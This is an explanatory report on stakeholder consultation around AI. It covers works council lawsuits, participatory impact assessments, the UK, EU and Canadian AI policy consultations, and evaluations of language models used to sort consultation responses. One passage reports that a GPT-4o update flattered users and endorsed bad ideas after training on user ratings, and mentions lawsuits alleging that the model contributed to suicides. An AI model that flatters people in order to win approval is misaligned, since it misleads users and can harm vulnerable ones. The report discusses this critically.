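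The other case began the same month, when a French company told its works council about a plan to introduce several AI applications. The council asked for a formal consultation, and the company eventually opened one but started using the tools before the council had given its opinion. The company argued that this was only a pilot. In February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled that the company had begun to put its plan into effect, because the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. The court suspended the tools until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages.

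The German council lost because the right it claimed, to withhold its agreement, did not apply. The French council won a suspension based on a weaker right, to be consulted. French employers must consult the works council before introducing new technology, but they may go ahead even if its opinion is negative. The council has one month to respond, or two if it hires an expert, which it can usually do largely at the employer's expense. If it doesn't respond in time, the law treats its opinion as negative and the employer can proceed. The suspension therefore protected the council's chance to influence the decision, but the company could still make the final decision itself.

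Both cases were urgent proceedings in lower courts, and neither settles the law of its country. They suggest that a duty to consult employees needs a defined body to consult, a deadline, and a judge who can stop the project if it is to work. Patients and benefit claimants rarely have any of these protections.

### Consultation within an impact assessment

*Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint on Article 27, responds to the lack of guidance by proposing a participatory process for deployers. An invented case shows what this might involve. A city wants a language model to read housing benefit applications, along with payslips and letters, and draft a recommendation for the caseworker. This system would be high-risk, unlike the chatbot that only explained forms.

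In the first step, scoping, the city lists the people affected: claimants, partners whose income appears in the documents, landlords who depend on the payments, and caseworkers. It asks an advice charity who is missing, and the charity adds people whose relatives fill in the forms for them. The city also writes down which decisions are still open, including whether to use the system at all.

Participants then receive ten sample recommendations, three of them wrong, with the documents behind each, rather than a description of the model's architecture, which wouldn't help them. They also learn what the city would do with the money if it didn't buy the system.

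The city consults claimants and caseworkers separately, because few claimants will criticise an official who decides on their rent. Claimants with irregular wages notice that the model treats one good month as their normal income. Caseworkers admit that on a busy day they would approve the drafts without reading the documents. A technical test could have revealed the first problem but probably not the second.

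Because of these findings, the city excludes claims with irregular income and requires caseworkers to record their own view before they can see the model's output. These changes remove much of the time saving, so the city has to reconsider whether the system is worth its price. An assessment is of little use if it can never lead to that kind of reconsideration.

Article 27 would require the city to report to the national authority, but not to the participants. The city should report to both, and list the suggestions it rejected. Under the Act, a deployer must update its assessment when it considers that something relevant has changed. Because that leaves the judgment to the deployer, the city commits in advance to repeating the exercise whenever there is a new version of the model, a new type of benefit, or a rise in successful appeals.

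Assessments of generative AI tend to document the risks better than the consultation. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, published a GDPR assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. It found four high risks and advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered the remaining serious risks to medium. Unlike most assessments, this one affected the product and was repeated, but it relied mainly on technical tests, documents and negotiations with Microsoft. SURF represented the institutions that would buy Copilot, and their interests do not always match those of a student whose emails it might search.

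### Listening after release

Some of the most useful information arrives only after release. Complaints usually come from people who have already suffered a loss and worked out that AI was involved. A claimant whose caseworker copied a mistaken AI draft may never find out. Since August 2026, anyone who believes someone has broken the AI Act has been able to complain to a national authority, but few duties apply to high-risk systems until the high-risk rules start.

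Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single complainant could see. They depend on staff who recognise an incident and aren't afraid to report it, and they work better for sudden failures than for slow ones. Staff will probably report a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, but they may not report one that gradually makes a lonely user more dependent on it.

User feedback is the most plentiful source of stakeholder views and the easiest to misread. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a comparison test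 seemed to like it. OpenAI had collected many reactions but had not asked anyone whether they wanted a chatbot that agreed with them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Four months later, OpenAI learned what users thought of a decision only after making it. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built work routines around the older model. Others valued its warmth, and a number described the change as losing a friend. They protested on Reddit and elsewhere, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. It returned within days, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

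On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who missed it had shaped the personality and settings of newer models. Two weeks' notice is better than none, but it is short for someone who has talked to the model every evening for a year. The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand, because free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. Even so, it probably represented hundreds of thousands of people.

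A protest shows how strongly some users feel, but it is a poor way to weigh their interests against other people's, so the protests don't prove that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. Strong attachment to a chatbot may be a reason to withdraw it. Families have sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model contributed to relatives' suicides, and the people it harmed were unlikely to be campaigning for its return.

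OpenAI could have found out about the attachment in July by asking a few hundred frequent users what they would miss. It could then have offered a transition period, a way to carry over a familiar tone, and support for people in distress, while still retiring the model. Consulting them in January would have been less useful, since the company had already set the date. A public authority that consulted that late would breach the Gunning principles. The rules on impact assessments would not have helped much, because they concern putting a system to use, not withdrawing one.

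### The case for light duties

The usual objections to a stronger duty to consult are cost, speed and trade secrets. The White House (2025) presented its revised memoranda as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and the federal chief information officer blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for the government's slow adoption of AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Both complaints concern the rules as a whole, of which consultation is a small part, but interviewing forty patients would be a noticeable expense for a small clinic.

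Deployers can avoid some of the cost of consultation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential to the fundamental rights impact assessments required by Article 27 of the AI Act. It argues that consulting expert bodies about the Act's questionnaire could make the process more cost-effective, because these bodies know both the law and the people affected. Clinics that use the same product could also share one consultation, and Article 27 already lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases.

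The objection that consultation is too slow is a better one, but it applies mainly to consulting on every version of a model. Developers replace their models every few months, and six weeks of consultation each time would be absurd. Patients mostly care what a hospital uses a model for, what it may decide and who checks it, and these things change far less often than the model does. Skipping consultation can also take longer. In the Nanterre case, a consultation with an expert would normally have taken two months. The company was under a court order to stop using its tools thirteen months after first presenting them in January 2024.

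Trade secrets seldom prevent useful consultation. People can judge a benefits system by its purpose, its mistakes and its appeals process without seeing its code or training data. Fraud detection is harder, because a public list of warning signs would help fraudsters. In that case, the authority could show the details to a few representatives who agree to keep them confidential.

The best argument for light duties is that compulsory consultation can become an empty routine, with a survey nobody reads and a paragraph lawyers copy from one assessment to the next. That is a reason to limit the duty to systems that help decide about someone's job, income, credit or care, and to exclude tools that tidy up meeting notes. Within those limits, a deployer that chooses not to consult should have to publish its reasons. This would take a page of writing and give the people affected something to challenge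 before the system starts making recommendations about them.

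## How have governments consulted on AI policy?

Governments decide how far companies must consult people, and they also consult on their own AI policies. Since 2024, Britain has asked whether developers should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without permission, the EU has had outsiders help write a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and Canada has collected ideas for a national strategy. In all three cases, participants volunteered, and officials then had to decide how much weight to give thousands of unrepresentative comments.

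### Britain: copyright and AI training

From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the British government asked for views on four options for copyright law and said which one it preferred. Under its preferred option, developers could copy any work they had lawful access to for "data mining", which includes training a model, unless the owner had opted out. They would also have to be more open about what they had used. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement to Parliament, gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form:

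| Option | Share of online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow data mining unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow all data mining, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

About 1,400 others replied by email, for a total of 11,520. Officials didn't count the preferences in the emails but found that they were generally similar to those of the other respondents.

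This was an open call and creators had the most to lose, so the respondents were not a representative sample of the public. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most responses reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and that fewer came from the technology sector. Most of the technology respondents favoured one of the two data-mining exceptions. The 88 per cent therefore mainly shows that far more creators than developers replied, and it can't be used to measure British public opinion.

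Campaigning explains only part of the support for licensing. More than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had supplied. If 3,000 of these came through the online form and all backed licensing, about 83 per cent of the remaining online respondents also chose it.

Officials can learn from the arguments in a lopsided set of replies, even when few people make them. Many creators argued that opting out would be impractical and that a broad exception would reduce the value of their work. Some AI developers and researchers disliked the same option because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not attract AI companies to Britain. The government had designed the option to give creators control and developers access, but it learned that many people on each side thought the option would fail them.

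After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without using AI. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 officials and analysts to the task. For each question, they recorded the themes and whether the respondent was broadly for or against, and they noted more complicated proposals separately. This also showed them, for example, that people who wanted compulsory licences often wanted developers to disclose their training data.

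Meanwhile, the House of Lords repeatedly added copyright protections to a data bill, and the House of Commons removed them. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* explains that the two houses compromised by requiring ministers to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by 18 March 2026. Ministers also held roundtables with both industries and set up four technical working groups with more than 50 members. The groups first met in late November and early December 2025, nine months after the consultation closed.

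On the last permitted day, the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out, but it did not choose another option. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in the market and in other countries' laws. It promised to gather more evidence and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work.

Lawyers were unimpressed by the government's report. The law firm Simmons & Simmons accused the government of delay in *A masterclass in can-kicking*, and Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, remarked that the report appeared to double as the government's reply to the consultation, or at least as its "current thinking". The charge of delay is fair, since Britain has for now ended up with the option that 7 per cent of online respondents chose, and writers are no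 better able than before to find out which models were trained on their books.

The consultation stopped a policy that ministers had publicly favoured, which few AI consultations have done. An authority can state a preference in advance without breaching the Gunning principles as long as it can still change its mind, as the government did here. The replies may not have been the main cause, because a press campaign and defeats in the Lords were also putting pressure on ministers. On the less contested question of works created solely by AI, the government agreed with most respondents and proposed removing their special copyright protection. Most respondents also wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data, but the government offered only to work with industry on best practice and left legislation for later.

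### The EU: a code of practice written in rounds

Britain asked people to comment once, on a finished set of options, while the EU published three drafts of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and invited comments on each. The AI Act sets fairly general duties for developers of these models, and the Code explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies.

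The European Commission's AI Office ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. They included AI companies, businesses that build on their models, publishers, academics and civil society organisations. Participants worked in four groups:

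- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- risk management and governance inside companies.

The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants could discuss each draft in their working group and send written comments. They had two weeks for the first draft, just under four for the second (over Christmas and New Year) and less than three for the third. A company with a policy team in Brussels could meet those deadlines, but a charity with one employee who follows AI probably couldn't meet all three in five months.

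In each round, the AI Office also invited providers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. In *Coded for privileged access* (April 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that these workshops gave large technology companies an unfair advantage. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies had much less opportunity to speak. In the large online meetings, they could type in questions and vote for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer.

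The AI Office explained that the chairs needed detailed information from model providers because providers would have to carry out what the Code required. It also promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants. The AI Act itself treats the groups differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

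It was reasonable to ask the companies separately which tests they could run and what these would cost, because nobody else knew. But companies have an interest in making safeguards sound difficult, and participants who only read the minutes afterwards can't challenge a claim when it is made. It would have been better to let a few independent engineers and civil society representatives attend, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

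The most bitter argument was over the list of risks. The first two drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that included large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, the compulsory list had four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a second list of risks for developers to consider, along with threats to privacy, democratic processes and the environment.

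In March 2025, some of the members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that demoting these risks would make protection of fundamental rights largely voluntary. Civil society organisations also objected to the demotion in a letter in April. The drafters had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, mediocre model can discriminate too. The critics could reply that the Act's definition also covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and that a biased model does more damage when hundreds of companies build on it.

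The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, restored part of what the critics wanted. The four risks remain the only ones that every developer of such a model must assess, but developers must also follow a set process to look for other systemic risks. The types they must consider include risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives discrimination as an example. The people affected still have no role in deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk of discrimination. If the developer concludes that it does not, the Code requires nothing further on the subject.

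Senior executives at Meta and Google criticised drafts of the Code in February 2025, and the American government's mission to the EU objected to it in the spring. Shortly before the final version appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to suspend the main duties of the AI Act for two years. Meta then refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Groups representing authors, performers and other rights holders said that the drafters had largely ignored their comments on copyright.

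The drafts are better evidence of whether a compromise is fair than complaints from every side, since a group with a weak case can complain as loudly as one with a strong case. Anyone can compare the versions to see when the entry on discrimination moved. The chairs summarised their main changes with each new draft, but individual comments received no public reply, so it is much harder to establish who persuaded the chairs to move it.

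### Canada: 64,600 answers in 30 days

Canada's consultation asked the broadest questions and was the shortest. From 1 to 31 October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, invited the public to help shape a new AI strategy. The official summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers, which made the consultation the largest in the department's history. A separate task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports, and ISED received almost 300 other letters and papers.

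The online form had 26 questions on eight themes, and the average participant answered fewer than six. That is understandable, because many were for specialists, such as how much computing capacity under Canadian control the country would need "and in what formats". Another asked what would help Canadian AI companies "own the podium". Three questions dealt with safety and public trust. None asked whether Canada should avoid some uses of AI altogether, and none mentioned job losses, data centres' energy use or payment for creators whose work trains models.

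Eighty-three per cent of participants answered as individuals. Little more can be said about them, because most participants did not give their sector or age. ISED's web page about the results, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, points to participation from several sectors, with 35 per cent from information technology, but that percentage is based on the 1,860 participants who named a sector, about one in six. Only 3,146 gave their age, and 5 per cent of those were 65 or older.

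#### How language models sorted the answers

Britain assigned 80 people to read 11,520 responses, while Canada's innovation department, ISED, used four language models to help analyse the responses it received: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, and smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ISED first used a survey program to find keywords, topics and positive or negative sentiment. The language models then cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and adjusted the system until it put at least 90 per cent of the answers into the right category. Outside researchers commented on the method and suggested ways to find minority opinions. ISED says this process saved months and describes the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

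A 90 per cent success rate could leave about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. Random errors would hardly affect a summary of the main themes, but errors mostly in sarcastic or unusual answers would hide the people the outside researchers wanted to find. ISED did not publish the instructions it gave the models or explain how it measured success.

The models also helped to write the summary. ISED discloses that it paraphrased some of their output and copied some of it directly, though it doesn't mark which passages it copied. (The paragraph with this disclosure appears twice in a row, in nearly identical words, which does little for the reader's confidence in the human review.)

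Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, called the process an "untrustworthy mystery box". In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost objected that participants could not opt out of having AI process their answers. Attard-Frost also objected that three of the four models came from American companies, even though the consultation was partly about reducing Canada's dependence on foreign technology. ISED removed names from the published answers, but Attard-Frost warned that descriptions of jobs, employers and personal experiences could still identify people.

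The law professor Teresa Scassa was more positive about this part of the consultation. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, she pointed out that other public bodies have probably used AI to process consultations without telling anyone. ISED disclosed its use of AI and published the answers and the experts' reports at the same time. Critics could therefore check the summary at once, without waiting for a freedom of information request, and two of them did.

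#### Two attempts to check the summary

ISED's summary contains almost no numbers on opinions. Respondents "strongly emphasized" some points and "cautioned against" others, but readers can't tell how many people held each view. The technology news site BetaKit therefore ran its own count, published as *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its journalists listed words for four themes and used a short program to search for them in the answers. They found words about economic growth in 35 per cent of entries, ethical harms in 32 per cent, environmental harms in 27 per cent and productivity in 21 per cent. When they combined the themes, economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and harms in 34.6 per cent.

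BetaKit's word count doesn't support its conclusion that Canadians were as concerned about the harms of AI as they were excited about its economic benefits. Someone who wrote that economic growth was no excuse for surveillance would have used a word from the list for growth. "Ethical" counted as a sign of concern about harm, though companies also use it to praise their own products. One of the official questions asked about the "business enabling environment", so some of the words counted as being about the environment may not have referred to nature. The participants also weren't a representative sample of Canadians.

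The count is still useful for checking emphasis. Participants often raised environmental harm even though no question mentioned it, which suggests the questions left out something many of them cared about. BetaKit asked the minister's office how the department had weighted the responses. A spokesperson did not comment on the weighting, but referred the journalists to the summary and data file and said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups.

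The second check was of how the government had summarized the experts' reports. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gave all 32 reports to two AI tools, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and compared their summaries with the official one. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) concluded that the government had softened what the experts wrote. Several experts warned that Canada was too slow to turn its research into products, and some thought that government grants had become counterproductive. They also disagreed about regulation: some wanted rules quickly, while others feared that Canada would slow down its own companies with broad rules and try to control technology it doesn't own. Geist found that the official summary presented trust as an aim that everybody shared and didn't mention its possible drawbacks.

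One weakness of Geist's method is that it uses one AI summary to criticise another. ChatGPT may have reported more disagreement because Geist asked for it. Some of the criticism is also overstated. Geist wrote that the official summary did not engage with government purchasing as a way to support companies, but it reports that experts wanted the government to become an early customer and to fix "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". Geist also thought that only the experts' reports were public, but the department had published the survey answers too. The criticism about regulation holds up, however, because ISED's summary of the experts' views on safety lists the measures they supported and reports no disagreement about whether to regulate or how fast.

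Scassa noticed something similar in the summary's conclusions. The body of the document records calls for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws, but the "general consensus" on public trust in the conclusions covers transparency, certification standards, audits and AI literacy, most of which a government can promote without passing a law. Scassa called this a "rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading in the first place".

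#### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Some of the people with the strongest objections never answered the survey. While it was still open, civil liberties groups, women's organisations, academics and others published an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, on the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's website. They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, which they considered biased towards business. They refused to take part in what they called a "pseudo-consultation" until the government made these changes. More than 160 organisations and experts had signed by the end of October, and 275 by the following March.

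The government did not extend the public's deadline, but it added a Black law student to the task force after Black academics protested that it had no Black members. In November the public-sector union CUPE (2025) complained that the task force favoured commercial and institutional interests, and asked for seats for unions and a wider range of civil society groups. The experts were also supposed to finish within about a month, but their reports did not appear until February. Scassa noted that the official summary does not mention the controversy.

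A boycott takes some legitimacy away from the organiser, but it also removes the boycotters' views from the data. Any later count of the answers, by a language model or a journalist, will understate their concerns. At least one signatory of the letter, the digital rights group OpenMedia, also sent in a submission, in which it welcomed a new strategy and criticised the process. That was probably the better tactic, because nobody can mistake a submission on file for a lack of interest.

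In January 2026 the boycotters opened their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) presented it as a "meaningful alternative" that would cover whether Canada should adopt AI, not only how. The organisers provided questions for people with different levels of knowledge and a guide for holding local discussions. They accepted submissions until 23 March, a week longer than planned.

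The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions. Some came from individuals, others from organisations, and about a dozen summarised local meetings. According to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026), the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and participants in one local discussion suggested a tax on companies that profit from AI. Several submissions raised job losses. Khoo sent the whole collection to the prime minister and other ministers on 30 March, stressing in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (2026) that the contributors' views had not been part of the official consultation.

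Comparing 65 with 11,300 would be unfair, because one submission can represent a roomful of people or an organisation with thousands of members. But the small number shows how hard it is to consult a country without a government's budget and publicity. The People's Consultation was also no more representative than the official one. Its organisers had already published a long list of AI's harms, which may have discouraged enthusiasts from taking part.

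#### What reached the strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy, called *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, as the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) records. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, credits the public consultation and the task force and writes that the strategy "reflects their voices". The official summary of the answers makes it possible to check:

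| What participants asked for | What the strategy offers |
|---|---|
| AI education for everybody | Free basic training, including for 1 million students |
| Computing capacity under Canadian control | A public supercomputer and support for large Canadian data centres |
| Independent audits and certification | A certification programme, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Strict rules for generative AI, with penalties and liability | Promised laws on privacy and online safety, but none specifically on AI |
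| Consent and payment for creators whose work trains AI | $50 million to help creators use AI "on their own terms" |
| Less energy and water use by data centres | A general commitment to clean energy and environmental standards |
| Caution about premature adoption | A target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034 |

The strategy follows participants' requests most closely on government spending and least closely on restrictions for companies. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026) thought the government was right not to copy the EU's AI Act, but could not understand why the strategy left out clear transparency requirements. The certification programme is voluntary, and the strategy does not require companies to disclose which works they trained their models on.

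Even where the strategy matches the consultation responses, they may not have shaped it. Before anyone had replied, ISED had announced that it wanted ideas on faster adoption, stronger Canadian companies, computing infrastructure, and trust and skills. All of these reappear among the strategy's six pillars, and the government would very likely have promised a supercomputer even if nobody had responded.

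Child protection is prominent in the strategy but hardly features in the consultation summary. Later events may better explain its prominence. In early 2026, Canadians learned that OpenAI had not told the police after flagging the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Solomon then met the company to demand better safeguards.

Some participants were satisfied. The University of Ottawa's internet policy clinic, CIPPIC, sent a submission, and *CIPPIC’s Initial Analysis of Canada’s AI Strategy* found that the strategy mirrored many of the clinic's positions. In National Magazine's *Canada’s AI strategy*, a director at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which also took part, praised the strategy's attention to talent and people. Neither organization can tell whether its submission made the difference, because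 the government has not explained which proposals it took from the consultation or why it rejected others. Solomon had said before the consultation that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation, and judging by the strategy, the 64,600 answers do not appear to have changed his mind.

### What other governments publish

Countries differ in how much they reveal about the comments they receive. The American government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received 10,068 comments in about five weeks. It put them online in April, three months before it released the plan. Anyone can read what OpenAI or a school librarian proposed, but the government did not explain how it had used the comments. Researchers can find similarities between the comments and the plan, but they cannot tell from these why officials chose one proposal over another.

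Japan's government more often replies to the comments it receives. When its Agency for Cultural Affairs consulted on draft guidance about AI and copyright in early 2024, it received about 25,000 comments in three weeks. The agency published a summary of the main points and its replies, so creators whose arguments it rejected could read its reasons. For binding regulations, Japanese law generally requires ministries to publish the results of a consultation and the reasons for their decision.

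China also consults on draft rules, but usually publishes neither the comments nor replies to them. In April 2023 its internet regulator issued draft rules for generative AI and gave the public a month to respond. The final version, issued in July, was noticeably less strict. Developers no longer had to guarantee that their training data was accurate, only to take effective measures to improve it, and the rules no longer applied to systems that were not open to the public. Companies and legal scholars had criticised the draft on both points, so the comments may have had more effect than Canada's did. Without the comments or an official reply, nobody outside the regulator can tell whether it listened to the public, to a few large companies or to other parts of the government.

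## Can AI read the answers, or replace the people asked?

Canada's method of sorting replies with language models is attractive to other governments. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. A language model can also interview people or imitate them, for example by filling in a questionnaire as if it were one of them. Each use needs its own evidence, since a model that sorts comments well may still be bad at guessing what a carer in Glasgow would write.

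### How a model sorts comments

Consult, a tool from the British government's Incubator for AI, has been through several published tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT: Consult* (2025) describes the procedure, which originally used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model adds background to each question and labels each reply as for or against the proposal. It then goes through the replies in batches, lists the themes people raise, merges similar ones, and rewords them so that none implies agreement or disagreement. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials can edit the list. Finally, the model marks every theme that applies to each reply.

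Analysts without AI do much the same. They read a sample, agree on a list of themes and assign themes from it to every reply, so evaluators can compare their choices with the AI's. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the AI's themes that a person also chose) with recall (the share of the person's themes that the AI found). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a person assigns themes A, B and C to a reply and Consult assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Evaluators calculate F1 for each reply and take the average.

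In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. In a larger test, reported in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers about disability benefits. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives the results for a review of the water industry. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a separate tool the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

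| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's choices first? | F1, AI and people | F1, two people or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water industry | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, development test | No | 0.75 | Not reported |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Not reported |

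The government concluded that Consult was at least as accurate as people, but its tests are weak evidence for this because the reviewers started from Consult's choices and corrected them. When two editors separately correct the same draft, each corrected version will usually resemble the draft more than it resembles the other editor's version, even if the draft is poor. Similarly, Consult could score 0.82 against a reviewer, and two reviewers only 0.71 against each other, without Consult being better than either of them.

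The press release makes another lopsided comparison. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match, while each group had only one.

In an early test, people sorted the replies better than Consult did. Two policy advisers matched a senior colleague's themes 70 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Consult. The tool has changed since then.

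The Department for Transport has more convincing evidence. Its tool scored 0.75 against people who had worked separately and 0.93 against researchers who corrected its output. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but people probably also accept choices they would not have made themselves. Where several people had sorted the same replies, the tool's sorting generally matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's. So a language model can probably sort replies into common themes about as well as a person, and it is far quicker. For the water review, Consult took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

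### Rare objections and hidden disagreement

A model can have a good average score and still miss the most useful comment. Suppose 5 of 2,000 replies point out that a new licence for cosmetic clinics would accidentally apply to hospital nurses. If the model misses this in all five and scores 0 instead of 1 on each, the average F1 falls by only 0.0025.

In the Scottish test, Consult could tick "Other" when a reply gave a reason that was not on the list. It did so 47 times, while the reviewers used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", so Consult had presumably missed reasons that some of those respondents gave. Reviewers also used "Other" for negative comments and sometimes by mistake, so not all 793 cases were missing themes. They later found that most of the missing themes had been on a longer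 list that Consult produced before merging similar themes.

In the disability benefits test, Consult did not have the option to choose "None of the above". Reviewers chose it for 4.5 per cent of the answers, which Incubator for AI took as a sign that the list of themes was complete enough. But those roughly 3,200 answers contained something that was not on the list, and officials should probably read them first.

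The evaluators' main defence is that policy depends on the order of the themes, not on exact counts. Makinson and colleagues call the rankings by Consult and the reviewers nearly identical. But on the question they chose as an illustration, Consult's most common theme came second in the reviewers' ranking, and on four of the six questions one theme's position differed by four or five places between the two rankings. The ranking in the disability benefits test excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers. This is reasonable for identifying the most common views, but a consultation is also supposed to find problems that only a few people have noticed.

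Neutral themes can hide disagreement as well. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, asked people for their top priority. Of the 361 who chose "other" and explained their answer, 9 per cent mentioned "regulation and accountability". The percentage doesn't show whether they wanted more regulation, less of it or a different regulator. Consult labels responses as for or against a proposal, which helps with simple questions but can't separate two people who oppose it for opposite reasons.

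People also miss rare points, because analysts often write their list of themes after reading only 100 to 200 replies. If 5 of 15,000 replies raise an objection, a random sample of 200 has about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. A model that processes every reply could do better, and the transport tool has a separate step that searches for rare themes. The tool found 90 per cent of the rare themes on the reviewers' final list. But the reviewers had mostly read a random sample, so an objection that both they and the tool missed would not count as an error.

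The tool also gives no useful warning when it is wrong. The Department for Transport had hoped to find doubtful cases using the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, but these were very high for every classification the team tested, including those that reviewers considered mistaken.

The simplest safeguard is for officials to read every reply that fits no theme and every long submission. The Water Commission's policy experts did read the long submissions individually. Organisers can also let participants correct the analysis. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that records group discussions and summarises them while everyone is still in the room, so that people can point out mistakes in the summary. In a written consultation, the organiser could publish the list of themes and give respondents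 a week to report what is missing.

Officials also have a legal reason to be careful with AI, because the Gunning principles require them to consider consultation responses. The official record for Consult includes unresolved concerns about whether officials who use AI will still properly read and consider all responses. Officials who have seen only a chart of themes would find it hard to show that they had considered an objection that isn't on it.

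Sorting responses more accurately also does not make an unrepresentative group of respondents representative, as Consultation Guru points out. The Water Commission received 50,114 responses, but 96 per cent came through four campaigns and only 1,605 through the official online form.

### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

An AI interviewer can ask people what they meant by their answers, which a questionnaire with open questions doesn't allow, and it can interview thousands of people at once. Anthropic first tried its interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews, on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI* and believes it is the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

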